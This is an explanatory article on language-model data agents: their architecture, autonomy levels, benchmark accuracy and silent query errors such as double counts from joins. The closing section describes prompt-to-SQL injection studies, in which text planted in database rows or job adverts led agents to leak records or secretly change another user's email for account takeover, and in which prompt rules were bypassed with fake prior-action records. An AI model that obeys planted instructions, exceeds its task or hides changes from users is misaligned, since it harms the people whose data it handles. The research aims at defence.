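# Data agents: language-model systems that query and change databases, and their safety problems

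## What data agents are and how they work

A data agent is a system that uses a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including code) to work with structured data. The model plans an analysis, writes and runs queries, reads the results, and continues until it can answer a question or take an action. People use data agents to question sales records in ordinary English, clean and merge files, and tune slow databases. Researchers have published them in growing numbers since 2023, and companies that sell cloud databases now offer their own.

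Data agents pose safety problems largely because they can log in to databases of important records and choose for themselves which records to read or change. They also often return a single number, which nobody can check just by looking at it.

### A small database

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with named columns and any number of rows. Take a small firm whose database has two of them. The first, `payments`, has five rows that come to 3,100 in all:

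| customer | region | amount |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | South | 400 |
| Baker | South | 600 |
| Chen | East | 500 |
| Diaz | East | 700 |
| Evans | North | 900 |

The other table, `contacts`, has the columns `customer` and `email`. Adams, who gave a home address and an office address, has two of its six rows, and each of the other customers has one.

The schema lists the tables, the columns in each, whether a column holds text or numbers, and which columns link one table to another (here `customer`, which is in both). It contains none of the records, so someone who read only the schema would not learn that Adams is in `contacts` twice.

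People and programs read and change such tables in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. A query is one request in that language. This one adds up the payments for each region:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM payments
GROUP BY region;
```

It returns three rows: South 1,000, East 1,200, North 900. A join combines tables. Joining `payments` to `contacts` on `customer` puts each payment beside every contact row with the same name, so the result has six rows instead of five, and Adams's payment of 400 appears in two of them. SQL also has commands that insert, alter and delete rows, and a user or program with the right permissions can run them as easily as a sum.

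Access-control rules attach such permissions to logins. An application commonly connects through a service account, a single login that it uses for all its users. If the firm's intern and its finance director both question the same assistant, the database receives both requests from one account and applies the same rules to each.

### One request, from question to report

Suppose a manager types: which region paid us most, what share of the total was that, and how do we reach the customers there?

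The model can only produce text, so it needs a host program to access the database. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names an action (such as running a query or a script) and supplies the inputs. The host program reads the message, carries out the action if its rules allow, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

With its first tool call the model fetches the schema. Region and amount are in `payments`, the addresses are in `contacts`, and so the plan is to total the payments by region, pick the largest, work out the share and then look up the addresses. The model writes the query shown above, the host program sends it to the database, and three rows come back. A careful agent inspects them before going on. Are there as many regions as there should be? Is any total missing or negative? (Had the model misspelt a column, it would find an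 error message here instead, and would rewrite the query.) Next it writes a line of Python, a general programming language, to divide 1,200 by 3,100, which gives 38.7 per cent. The address query has to wait until now, because it needs the name of the winning region:

```sql
SELECT payments.customer, contacts.email
FROM payments
JOIN contacts ON payments.customer = contacts.customer
WHERE payments.region = 'East';
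```

The database returns one row for Chen and one for Diaz. The agent reports that East paid the most, 1,200 or 38.7 per cent of the total, and lists the two addresses. Text-to-SQL, the older task of translating a question into a query, is only one step in this process.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Data Agents*, write the loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (the schema, the size of the data, how the values are distributed) and combines it with the user's instruction $q$ and its own earlier actions to produce the next action:

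$$a_t = f(q, s_t, (a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}))$$

Here $f$ is the language-model agent. Running $a_t$ turns the state into $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. The manager's two queries only read the data, so the data never change. When the agent cleans a table, each action changes the data that the next action works on.

Their own example is a larger request, for weekly revenue by product category over the past quarter, with a flag on any week that falls more than 20 per cent below the one before. They split it into eight subtasks: parsing the request, loading the schema, planning the query, selecting the data, joining in the product categories, aggregating by week, detecting the drops and writing the report. Each subtask depends on the one before it, so there is no second route to the answer that might expose a mistake.

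Parsing a request is harder than it looks because people ask vague questions. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, cite a test of an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent recovered about 60 per cent of the testers' predefined findings when the goal was well specified and about 40 per cent when it was vague.

The system that runs this loop has six parts: a model, working state, tools, data, an execution environment and policies. The model does the planning and writing. The working state, which the agent carries from step to step, consists of the request, the plan, earlier results and, in long jobs, stored intermediate tables. The tools are the actions available to the agent, which in the manager's case are a schema reader, a query runner and a Python interpreter. The execution environment is the database engine and the machine that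 runs the scripts. Policies are the rules on what the agent may do, and they range from a sentence in the model's instructions to a permission on the service account. The model may misread or ignore an instruction, but the database enforces permissions whatever the model writes.

Li, Luo and colleagues, in *Data Agents*, a set of tutorial slides, divide the same machinery more finely, into seven layers, and set security and governance beside the stack as a concern of every layer. Their three illustrative scenarios also show how far the work extends beyond answering questions. In one, an analyst complains that a dashboard query takes 42 seconds, and the agent reads the logs and the database's execution plan, tries a rewritten query and new indexes, and gets it down to 3.8. In another it merges customer records from four sources and publishes the resulting table. The third, a search for the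 cause of a fall in revenue, ends in a report for executives. (The figures are made up for teaching.)

### Six levels of autonomy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, define a data agent as a system that takes a task $T$, raw data $D$, an environment $E$ and language models $M$ and produces an output $O$:

$$A : (T, D, E, M) \to O$$

The term "data agent" covers both a chatbot that suggests one query and a system that builds its own analysis across a whole company's files. The survey criticizes this looseness. Users who misjudge what a system can do will reject good answers or rely on bad ones. If an agent working beyond its abilities leaks data or misleads someone making a decision, it is unclear whether the operator or the vendor is liable. Without a common standard, buyers cannot compare products, and vendors can make vague or inflated claims.

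The remedy comes from cars. The word "self-driving" once covered everything from driver assistance to high autonomy, and the Society of Automotive Engineers answered with a standard, J3016, that sorts driving automation into six levels according to how driver and machine share responsibility. Zhu and colleagues do the same for data work:

| Level | Sets the task | Plans the steps | Executes them | Answers for the result |
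|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | human | human | human | human |
| L1, assistance | human | human | human, using the model's suggestions | human |
| L2, partial autonomy | human | human | agent | human |
| L3, conditional autonomy | human | agent | agent | agent, under human supervision |
| L4, high autonomy | agent | agent | agent | agent; the human only receives the output |
| L5, full autonomy | agent | agent, inventing new methods | agent | agent; no human takes part |

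In the survey's notation, $\pi$ stands for planning the pipeline and $\varepsilon$ for executing it, and a subscript shows whether the human ($H$) or the agent ($A$) does it. At L2, the human plans and the agent executes ($\pi_H$, $\varepsilon_A$). At L3, the agent does both ($\pi_A$, $\varepsilon_A$). L4 adds a function by which the agent discovers the task itself.

At L1, the manager's assistant would write the query for regional totals, and an analyst would run it and check the result. An L2 agent would run the query itself and fix it after an error, following steps that a programmer had set in advance. At L3, the manager could ask why customers are leaving, and the agent would decide which data to gather, how to clean them and what to compute, while the manager reviewed the plan and the outcome. An L4 agent would notice unprompted that East had overtaken South, and would investigate.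 An L5 agent would devise a new statistical method when the existing ones fell short. The agent in the example above falls somewhere between L2 and L3, because it chose the order of its steps, but only for a narrow kind of task and with tools that someone else had fixed.

The last column of the table is the weak part of the scheme. It assigns responsibility to the agent from L3 upwards, but a program cannot pay damages. The scale was supposed to help decide whether the operator or the vendor is responsible, but it doesn't do so at the levels where that is hard to decide. Zhu and colleagues concede something close to this when they find that accountability for the most advanced existing systems still rests with the people who supervise and design them.

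### Where existing systems stand

Many recent systems are at L2 in the survey's classification. ReFoRCE, for example, translates questions into SQL and runs trial queries to explore a database's columns. D-Bot uses a team of specialised agents to find the cause of a database fault. Both act on live feedback and follow procedures that people designed. DIN-SQL is an L1 system that uses prompting to break a question into parts and returns a query for someone else to run.

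Nothing has reached L3. Zhu and colleagues put eleven systems in a class just short of it, which they call "Proto-L3", six from universities and five from industry. Most of these assemble their pipelines from operations that people defined beforehand. Their scope is usually narrow as well, with little coverage of database tuning or fault diagnosis, and when a step fails they tend to patch the step and not to ask whether the strategy was wrong, so that they can get stuck in a loop. L4 and L5 are, so far, descriptions of systems that nobody has built. (One should know that the survey's corresponding authors, Guoliang Li and Yuyu Luo, helped to build some of the systems they grade, iDataLake and DeepEye among them.)

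Commercial data agents include Snowflake's Cortex, which uses a search service to work across tables and documents, and Google's BigQuery, which handles only structured data and helps with query optimisation, data preparation and analysis. Xata Agent maintains the database itself by tuning its configuration, optimising queries and diagnosing faults. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the tutorial slides, also places agents from Databricks and ByteDance in the same class.

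These are the researchers' descriptions of the products as of 2025. They list tasks but do not establish what each product is allowed to do. "Tunes the configuration" could mean that the agent recommends a setting or that it applies one, depending on the login the customer grants and whether a person must approve the change. Luo and colleagues therefore include human confirmation, logging and rollback among the guarantees to examine in commercial products. Buyers, and anyone who expects the product to be attacked, would want to know about these guarantees before the level number.

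The survey's subtitle is "Emerging Paradigm or Overstated Hype?", but its conclusion does not return to that question. The levels assigned to existing systems partly answer it. Luo and colleagues mention products marketed as fully autonomous "data scientists", which would be L5, but the best systems in either paper have not fully reached L3. A stronger model alone would not close the gap, because the levels depend on who designs the pipeline and how wide the task is. Putting a better model inside an L2 system's fixed pipeline would make the system more accurate but leave it at L2.

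### How data agents differ from text agents

Data agents and text agents run the same loop of planning, tool calls and inspection. A data agent calls SQL engines, data loaders, profilers that summarise a table's contents, and checkers that test whether two queries are equivalent. A text agent works mainly on documents, web pages and messages, and usually uses search engines, calculators and web services.

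Data agents differ from text agents more in their environment than in their tools. A text agent can normally read the passage it relies on. Tables are often far too large for that, so a data agent works from the schema, a few sample rows and the results of its queries. The model has not read most of the records behind its answer. In the manager's case, the database added Diaz's 700 to Chen's 500 and returned 1,200 to the model, which never processed the 700 itself.

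Data agents also differ from text agents in what they produce. Text agents write prose, plans and conversation for people to read, while data agents produce queries, cleaned tables, charts and configurations, which Zhu and colleagues call verifiable artefacts. They are verifiable in that anyone with access can rerun the query. But a wrong query returns the same wrong number every time, so the checker still has to judge whether the query fits the question. A reader can check a text agent's quotation against its source, but the figure of 38.7 per cent is not in any row of the database. Checking it requires its provenance, the record of which inputs it came from and how it was calculated.

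Errors can also spread from one step to the next. Suppose somebody typed a stray letter in Diaz's 700 and a cleaning step removes the row. East falls to 500 and the total to 2,400, so South now leads with 41.7 per cent and the agent fetches the addresses of Adams and Baker. Every step after the cleaning worked correctly, and no error message appeared. Zhu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a misread schema leads to a wrong query, then to flawed preparation, misleading analysis and finally a bad decision. The damage can also stay hidden. According to Rahman and colleagues, up to 27 per cent of failures on DSEval, a benchmark for data-science agents, came from silent corruption of the working state, such as a table the agent had overwritten in place, even where the final output was correct.

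Data agents' errors tend to spread much further than those of general agents, because other people's reports and dashboards routinely draw on the same tables the agent uses. Zhu and colleagues write in their survey that data agents need reliability across a whole downstream workflow, whereas general agents emphasise the response and the task at hand. Luo and colleagues go further, claiming that general agents' errors stay local while data agents' errors cascade. That seems too strong, since a text agent that misreads an email and then books travel based on it has also passed an error down a chain.

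### Trust and safety mechanisms in 45 systems

Rahman and colleagues surveyed what the builders of such systems do about these risks. They screened 587 papers, read about 200 in full and kept 45 systems. Each system had to use a language model as its main reasoning component, operate on structured data or code, and support at least one stage of a data-science project. According to the abstract, over 90 per cent of the 45 lack explicit trust and safety mechanisms. The same figure appears later in the paper for security, privacy and compliance mechanisms.

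The survey's own table does not support the broader wording. Its trust and safety column reads "None" for 24 of the 45 entries, or 53 per cent (including one that reads "None (Unit Test)"). The other 21 most often list a person who reviews the work, an explanation for the user or an automatic check of the output. Only about four entries (just under 9 per cent) suggest a limit on what the agent can do: guard rails in AgentSafe, code-safety checks in AutoGen, validation guard rails in Data Formulator and a browser environment for WebVoyager. The 90 per cent figure may therefore be fair for security in the narrow sense but wrong for trust and safety as a whole, though this is a guess, since Rahman and colleagues give no count alongside it.

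Both figures describe research prototypes as their papers present them, so the table could not record protections that a company adds when it deploys one, such as a restricted login. The sample also includes some systems that are only loosely data agents. AutoGen is a general framework for building teams of agents, and the table marks four of the 45, including WebVoyager, as outside the data-science lifecycle.

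Still, the kind of mechanism matters more than the percentage. Unit tests, explanations and output checks are meant to catch unintentional mistakes in the analysis. Unit tests do very little against prompt injection, in which the model follows planted text as if it were an instruction from its user, or membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Rahman and colleagues find both threats largely unaddressed.

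## Queries that run but give the wrong answer

A query can run without error but answer a slightly different question from the one asked. An error message would prompt the agent or a person to correct the query, but an ordinary-looking number gives nobody a reason to check it. Weeks may pass before anyone notices the mistake, and by then it is hard to work out which step went wrong.

The same mistake can sometimes either stop a run or produce a wrong answer that looks normal. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, describe an agent that has to compute monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its source file lists all the member companies for each date in one text field, separated by commas, but the agent expects one column per company. If its code breaks on this, the run produces nothing and somebody fixes it. If the code takes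 the first company in each row, the agent delivers a normal-looking table that tracks one company's stock instead of the index.

### The double count

Suppose the manager of the small firm asks for the total of all payments, and the agent, which has just been looking up addresses, keeps the join in its query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(payments.amount)
FROM payments
JOIN contacts ON payments.customer = contacts.customer;
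```

The database returns 3,500, but the true total is 3,100. Adams has two rows in `contacts`, so the sum counts the 400 twice. The SQL is valid, so the database runs it without an error, and 3,500 looks plausible for a firm of this size.

The same join distorts the regional totals more. It raises South's total from 1,000 to 1,400, above East's, so the agent reports that South paid the most, with 40 per cent of the total. The error then carries into the address query, as happened when a cleaning step removed Diaz's payment.

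The duplicate isn't visible in the schema, but an agent could find it by counting the rows before and after the join. Tracing the total back to its records would also show that Adams's payment was counted twice. Repeating the calculation in Python and comparing the results catches some errors, but Python code with the same join also returns 3,500.

Repairing the query with `SUM(DISTINCT payments.amount)` is unreliable because it adds each different amount only once. It returns the right answer here, 3,100, only because no two customers paid the same amount. If Baker had also paid 400, the true total would be 2,900, but the repaired query would return 2,500.

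Even experienced people sometimes forget to remove duplicate rows. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked 121 reference queries that specialists had written for a well-known text-to-SQL benchmark. Four of them left in duplicates created by a join or a similar operation.

### Wrong tables, vague questions and missing values

Table names can mislead an agent. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "How many sales activities does each account have?", asked of a database with tables called `ActivityHistory`, `Task` and `Event`. An agent that goes by the names will pick `ActivityHistory`, but that table holds change logs, so the agent returns a count of changes. The firm keeps its actual activities in `Task` and `Event`. The agent could discover this by sampling a few rows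 or reading queries that people had run before. Ang and colleagues want such discoveries stored so that later agents don't have to repeat them.

Questions can also have more than one reasonable meaning. One test question that Jin and Zhu examined asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis" in a medical database where the patient table and the examination table each have a diagnosis column. Another asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, which has been held in many years. An agent has to choose one meaning, and if it doesn't say which, the user can't tell that it made a choice. Errors can also come from not knowing the subject. In Formula One results, "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the leader, and an annotator who didn't know this failed to count such drivers as finishers.

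Errors caused by missing values are harder to notice. SQL marks a missing value as null, and most functions that summarize a column skip nulls without warning. *ETM* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate text-to-SQL, gives a pair of queries that count dogs, one with `count(dog_id)` and one with `count(*)`. The two agree only if every dog has an identifier. If Evans's payment of 900 were missing from the firm's table, SQL would divide the remaining 2,200 by four and report an average of 550. Someone who took the blank to mean "paid nothing" would want 440. Which figure is right depends on why the value is missing, and the table doesn't record that.

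### Execution accuracy

Researchers measure text-to-SQL systems by giving them a set of questions, each with a reference query that a person has written and a database to run it on. The usual measure is execution accuracy. It counts a system's query as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. *Seq2SQL* (2017), which introduced a collection of 80,654 examples called WikiSQL, defined it as

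$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ex}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{ex}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $N_{\mathrm{ex}}$ the number of queries that returned the correct result. The alternative was to compare the text of the two queries, which fails a correct query for being worded differently. Execution accuracy avoids that, and it became the standard measure on later benchmarks, including Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023).

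Execution accuracy can pass a wrong query because, as *Seq2SQL* already described, a query that does not match the question can still return the right result. The `SUM(DISTINCT ...)` query above would count as correct on the firm's database. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the case of a query that should select employees earning more than 50,000 but leaves out the condition. If everyone in the test database earns more than that, the query passes. Execution accuracy can also fail a correct query for returning its columns in a different order.

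One remedy is to run both queries on several databases, which makes a wrong query easier to detect. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) proposed this and found that it reliably approximates whether two queries mean the same thing. The problem persists where testers use a single database. When Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, they had to change the data for six because wrong queries were returning the right results. In the lap-time question, the reference query sorted the times as text, where "11:00" comes before "2:00". No time in the database exposed the error until they added one of eleven minutes.

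### When the reference query is wrong

Execution accuracy also depends on the reference query being right. Jin and Zhu audited reference queries from two benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD Mini-Dev is a selection of 498 distinct questions from BIRD. Spider 2.0-Snow is a much harder successor to Spider, with databases that average 812 columns. It has 547 questions, of which 121 had public reference queries.

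The audit began with an agent, built on OpenAI's o3, that ran up to 30 rounds of checks on each example and reported what looked wrong. Two people then judged each report independently, and a group of four settled disagreements. Finally, they searched the same databases for repeats of the confirmed errors.

They found faults in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8 per cent) and 76 of the 121 Spider examples (62.8 per cent). An earlier audit by a team at Arcwise had found 161 in the BIRD selection. The most common fault in both benchmarks, in about 58 per cent of the faulty examples, was a misunderstanding of the data or the schema, a category that includes double counts from joins.

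These rates include ambiguous questions, where the reference query reflects one of several defensible readings. The Spider figure is for the reference queries as of August 2025, and the benchmark's team updated them that October.

Correcting the questions nevertheless had a large effect on scores. Jin and Zhu found that 48 of their 100 sampled questions needed correction, and reran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent, moving from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 per cent, partly because on two questions it had left out the same `DISTINCT` as the annotator, so its mistakes had matched the faulty reference queries and been scored as correct. The old and new rankings were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical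 order). With 100 questions, each is worth a full percentage point, so small changes in rank mean little, but CHESS's 19-point gain is large.

A buyer who chose a system from the BIRD leaderboard could therefore have chosen badly. If a system's published accuracy is, say, 70 per cent, some of the answers marked right may be wrong, and some of the other 30 per cent may be right.

### From single queries to whole analyses

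Later benchmarks test the longer work that data agents do instead of single queries. KramaBench, which Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues published in 2025, has 104 or 105 tasks (papers differ on the count) in six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfires. The agent receives raw files and must find the relevant ones, clean and combine them, and compute an answer.

Scores on it have risen quickly. In February, *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) listed 22.1 per cent for the best version of the benchmark's own baseline agent and 50.0 per cent for the strongest system in its comparison, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7. In October, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reported 82.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are averages, and scores varied widely between fields. Both models scored 93.1 on the wildfire tasks and 50.0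 on archaeology.

The October paper also tested a way to prevent errors like the `ActivityHistory` one, a "semantic layer" that gives the agent descriptions of what the data mean. It did not help, and the overall score fell by 0.9 points for Opus 5.5 and by 1.4 for Astra. This is a little surprising, though very capable models may already work out most of what such a layer contains.

For another of its measures, a language model judges how many of the steps that human annotators thought essential appear in the code the agent ran. Opus 5.5 scored only 35.8 and Astra 45.7. The agents may have found valid shortcuts, or the judge may have missed some steps. Some right answers may also have come from analyses that would fail on different data, as with the single queries above. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

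Two other benchmarks include work that has no single correct result. *FDABench* (2025) has 2,007 tasks over six types of data, and marks both structured answers and open-ended reports. It tested 12 models in four kinds of workflow and concluded that the structure of the analysis and the handling of tools mattered more than the complexity of the query. Pairing a strong reasoning model with an elaborate workflow could make the results worse. *DAComp* (2025) has two kinds of task. In the first, the agent works as a data engineer and designs, builds and later revises a whole repository of data-processing code. In the second, it works as an analyst and writes a report with recommendations, given prepared data and an open question. Execution accuracy can't be used to mark such a report, because there is no reference result to compare it with.

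### Finding the data in the first place

An agent can also go wrong before it writes any query, by not finding the right data. *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a collection of Wikipedia and American government data with about 40 million files totaling 9.5 terabytes. Each of its 1,007 questions requires 13 documents on average.

In one example, the agent must find the neighbourhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, list their elementary schools, keep those with an average class size of at most ten between 2008 and 2011, and pick the one with the fewest violent incidents. An agent that misses a neighbourhood can still name a real school, which looks just like a correct answer.

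Wang and colleagues tested seven models, all released by the end of 2025, and marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the full set, at 32.9 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 18.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent, but they ran it only on a smaller set of 135 questions because of its cost. Ang and colleagues, from the same laboratory at Columbia University, report that all seven models scored 23 per cent or below. They also put the average at 7.67 documents per question, so they were probably describing an earlier version of the benchmark. Newer models have improved so much on KramaBench that these scores are likely to be out of date.

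Both papers blame the failures mainly on search. For the smaller set, Wang and colleagues sorted each attempt by the furthest stage it reached:

| Outcome | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned none of the required data | 31 | 20 |
| Search returned some, but the agent opened none of it | 56 | 19 |
| Agent downloaded a required file but never examined it | 4 | 2 |
| Agent examined a required file and still answered wrongly | 20 | 49 |
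| Correct | 24 | 45 |

GPT-5.2 fits the diagnosis. In 87 of its 111 failures it never opened a required file, and in most of those cases its search had already returned one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits less well, since 49 of its 90 failures came after it had examined at least one of the right files. Some of those may also be search failures, because an agent that opened one required file could still have missed many others (Sonnet opened about 13 per cent of the required documents on this set). But Sonnet, the better model, got further before it went wrong, and an answer based partly on the right data is harder to recognise as wrong than one based on none of it.

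### Getting the agent to mention the problem

A wrong answer would do less harm if the agent warned the user why it might be wrong. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether agents do this when they prepare raw data for analysis. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten families of tasks and 33 variants, built around known hazards in the data, such as inconsistent units or sources that disagree. Only some variants include a hint about the hazard. The benchmark scores whether the agent prepared the data correctly separately from whether it mentioned the hazard.

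They then changed how the agent worked. In the plain version, the model carried out the task directly. In the structured version, it first wrote a plan that set out the goals, the inputs and the points its answer should cover, then did the work and checked the result, which it either corrected or referred to a person. The prompts contained no hints about particular tasks.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the share of hazards that the agent mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90 across 38 test conditions, each run three times. For hazards that the task had not hinted at, the share rose from 0.57 to 0.74. The average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure depends largely on what the agent's procedure requires, and only partly on what the model can notice.

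The result supports this for Haiku, but less strongly than the averages suggest. The plan accounted for 57 per cent of the gain in score, and reading Haiku's answers more tolerantly accounted for 48 per cent, since it had often submitted acceptable work in the wrong format. Having the model check its finished work and retry added only 6 per cent. Losses elsewhere partly offset these gains. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the structure.

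The measure is also generous, because it searches the agent's written answer for keywords and counts the real hazards mentioned without a matching penalty for false alarms. An agent that attached a long list of routine warnings to every table might score well without being useful. The plain agents also missed some kinds of hazard almost every time. Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned a problem with units, but between them they missed 36 of 37 cases in which a file's documentation described a different format from the one in the file.

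### Proving that two queries are equivalent

When a real user asks a question, nobody has written a reference query for it. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) gives this as one reason why execution accuracy is impractical outside a benchmark. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) does not need a reference query. It has a model translate the same question into SQL twice, for example once for speed and once for readability, and then tries to prove that the two queries return the same result on every possible database with that schema.

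The proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. SeQLean turns both queries into mathematical functions and tries a series of proof methods. It also generates small databases at random and looks for one on which the results differ. If neither succeeds, a language model may suggest a proof or a counterexample, which SeQLean accepts only after Lean has checked it. There are three outcomes:

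- **Proved:** the queries agree on every database that fits the schema and any stated assumptions.
- **Refuted:** SeQLean has found a database on which they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.
- **No verdict:** it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The claim that the firm's two queries, with and without the join, are equivalent should be refuted, since one payment and two addresses are enough to make their totals differ. The data's owner can also supply assumptions. If someone had declared that every customer has exactly one row in `contacts`, the two queries would be equivalent under that assumption, but the query with the join would still return 3,500 on the firm's data, where the assumption is false. SeQLean does record each assumption that a proof uses, so a person can check it.

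No program can settle every such pair, because query equivalence is undecidable in general. Gadgil and colleagues tested SeQLean on two existing collections of query pairs. It resolved 112 of 397 pairs (28 per cent) taken from the rules of a query optimiser and 42 of 64 (66 per cent) from research papers. In the first collection, 136 pairs used SQL that SeQLean doesn't support, and it ran out of time on another 128. Its search also returned 15 counterexamples there, all spurious, which Gadgil and colleagues discarded.

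None of these pairs came from a question in ordinary language. SeQLean's stated aim is more accurate translation, but the tests measure how often it can compare two queries, so the size of any gain in accuracy is unknown.

SeQLean also treats a table as a set, in which identical rows count once. Gadgil and colleagues defend this by arguing that real tables usually have a unique key. But the firm's `payments` table has none, so if Adams paid 400 twice, the two rows would be identical and SeQLean would treat them as one payment.

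A more basic limit is that two equivalent queries may both fail to answer the question. Gadgil and colleagues consider it unlikely that both would be wrong in exactly the same way. That would be a good argument if the mistakes were independent, but the same model writes both queries from the same schema. Even a person and a program can make the same mistake, as the missing `DISTINCT` in BIRD showed. A model that goes by table names may well count rows in `ActivityHistory` both times when asked about sales activities. SeQLean could then correctly prove the two queries equivalent, though both would return the number of changes in the log instead of the number of activities.

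## Instructions planted in database content

People outside a firm write much of the text in its database. Customers enter their own names and addresses, applicants describe themselves, and buyers leave reviews. An ordinary program stores and displays this text without acting on its meaning. But a data agent passes it to a language model, and if any of it reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, with whatever permissions the agent's login has.

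### SQL injection

Databases had a similar problem long before language models. Suppose the firm has a web page where customers type in their name and see what they have paid. The simplest way to build it is to paste the name into the text of a query, between quotation marks:

```sql
SELECT amount FROM payments WHERE customer = 'Baker';
```

This works for Baker, but a customer named O'Brien would get an error, because the apostrophe ends the quotation early and the database tries to read the rest of the name as SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker exploits this by typing a "name" that ends the quotation and continues with a working command, such as one that returns everyone's payments or deletes the table. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces SQL injection to input that the database can interpret as part of a command rather than as data.

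The remedy is to send the query and the name separately. The program first sends a query with a placeholder:

```sql
SELECT amount FROM payments WHERE customer = ?;
```

The database works out the whole structure of the command from this: read one column of one table, and keep the rows where `customer` equals some value. The name arrives separately and can only fill in that value. If it contains quotation marks or SQL commands, the database compares them with the names in the column like any other characters and finds no match. Programmers call this a parameterised query. It is reliable because it works without anyone having to recognise malicious input.

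### When a model writes the query

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterized SQL query. The host program gives it a single text containing the developer's instructions, the schema, the user's question and the rows that earlier queries returned. The developer can mark where the rows begin, but the model processes everything together, and nothing guarantees that text in a database row will affect only the answer and not the next query.

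Suppose the firm adds a `message` column to `contacts`, and Baker submits a message containing instructions for any AI assistant that might read it. The website uses a parameterised query, which correctly stores the text as a value. Later the manager asks an agent to summarise the customers' messages. The agent reads Baker's message, and its next query fetches everyone's payments.

That query is complete, valid SQL. Tools that detect SQL injection check the places where a program inserts outside values into a query, and this query has none. For this reason, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) decided against using these tools in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*.

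Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the attacker puts it in data that somebody else's agent will read. An indirect attack requires no access to the agent, and the victim only has to ask an ordinary question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Agents Under Attack* that the text can be in metadata or table comments as well as in cells. An agent may read these along with the schema, before it reads any records.

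Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model in such attacks usually carries the attacker's influence into a component that already trusts whatever it receives, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. This seems only partly right for databases. Few developers would let website visitors submit whole SQL queries, but a developer who gives a public chatbot an unrestricted login more or less allows this.

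### The first systematic study

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues in Lisbon tested these attacks, named them prompt-to-SQL injection, and described their work as the first study of the subject. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) had already shown that commercial tools could produce harmful queries, but those tools left the user to run them, whereas the systems in the Lisbon study ran queries automatically.

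The group built a small job marketplace with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. They gave the chatbot a login that could run any command on any table, so the model was the only safeguard. One version could run only one query per question, and the other, an agent, could run several.

With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot did whatever a visitor asked, including deleting a table, changing somebody's phone number and listing all the users. The group then added a rule to the prompt forbidding any command that alters data. A plain request to ignore the rule failed, but an input that imitated the record of an earlier, successful deletion worked every time. Another rule restricted answers to the logged-in user's records, and a visitor bypassed it by claiming to be someone else.

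The indirect attacks used text planted in a job advertisement. In one test, the text made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. This always worked on the single-query version but only 60 per cent of the time on the agent, which otherwise left the advertisement out or listed it with the other jobs. In a more serious test, a user asked for the descriptions of all the jobs, and the agent changed a third person's email address to the attacker's before answering. Its answer mentioned neither the change nor the advertisement. The attacker could then take over that person's account through password recovery. This attack needs more than one query, so it works only on an agent, where it succeeded in all 30 runs.

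The group also tried six other models. Five of the seven, including GPT-3.5, could run both versions of the chatbot reliably, and all five were vulnerable. GPT-4 was the most resistant. The group could not reproduce the email attack on it in the 2023 paper, but reported in the 2025 version, presented at a software-engineering conference, that the attack worked. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 changed the address and then either revealed the attack in their answer or repeated the update endlessly. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with complex instructions, not to their detecting an attack. A more capable model might therefore carry out a planted instruction more competently, if it follows the instruction at all.

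For the 2025 version, the group hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that they could try. They worked on private copies, so the result does not show that anybody had attacked the live versions.

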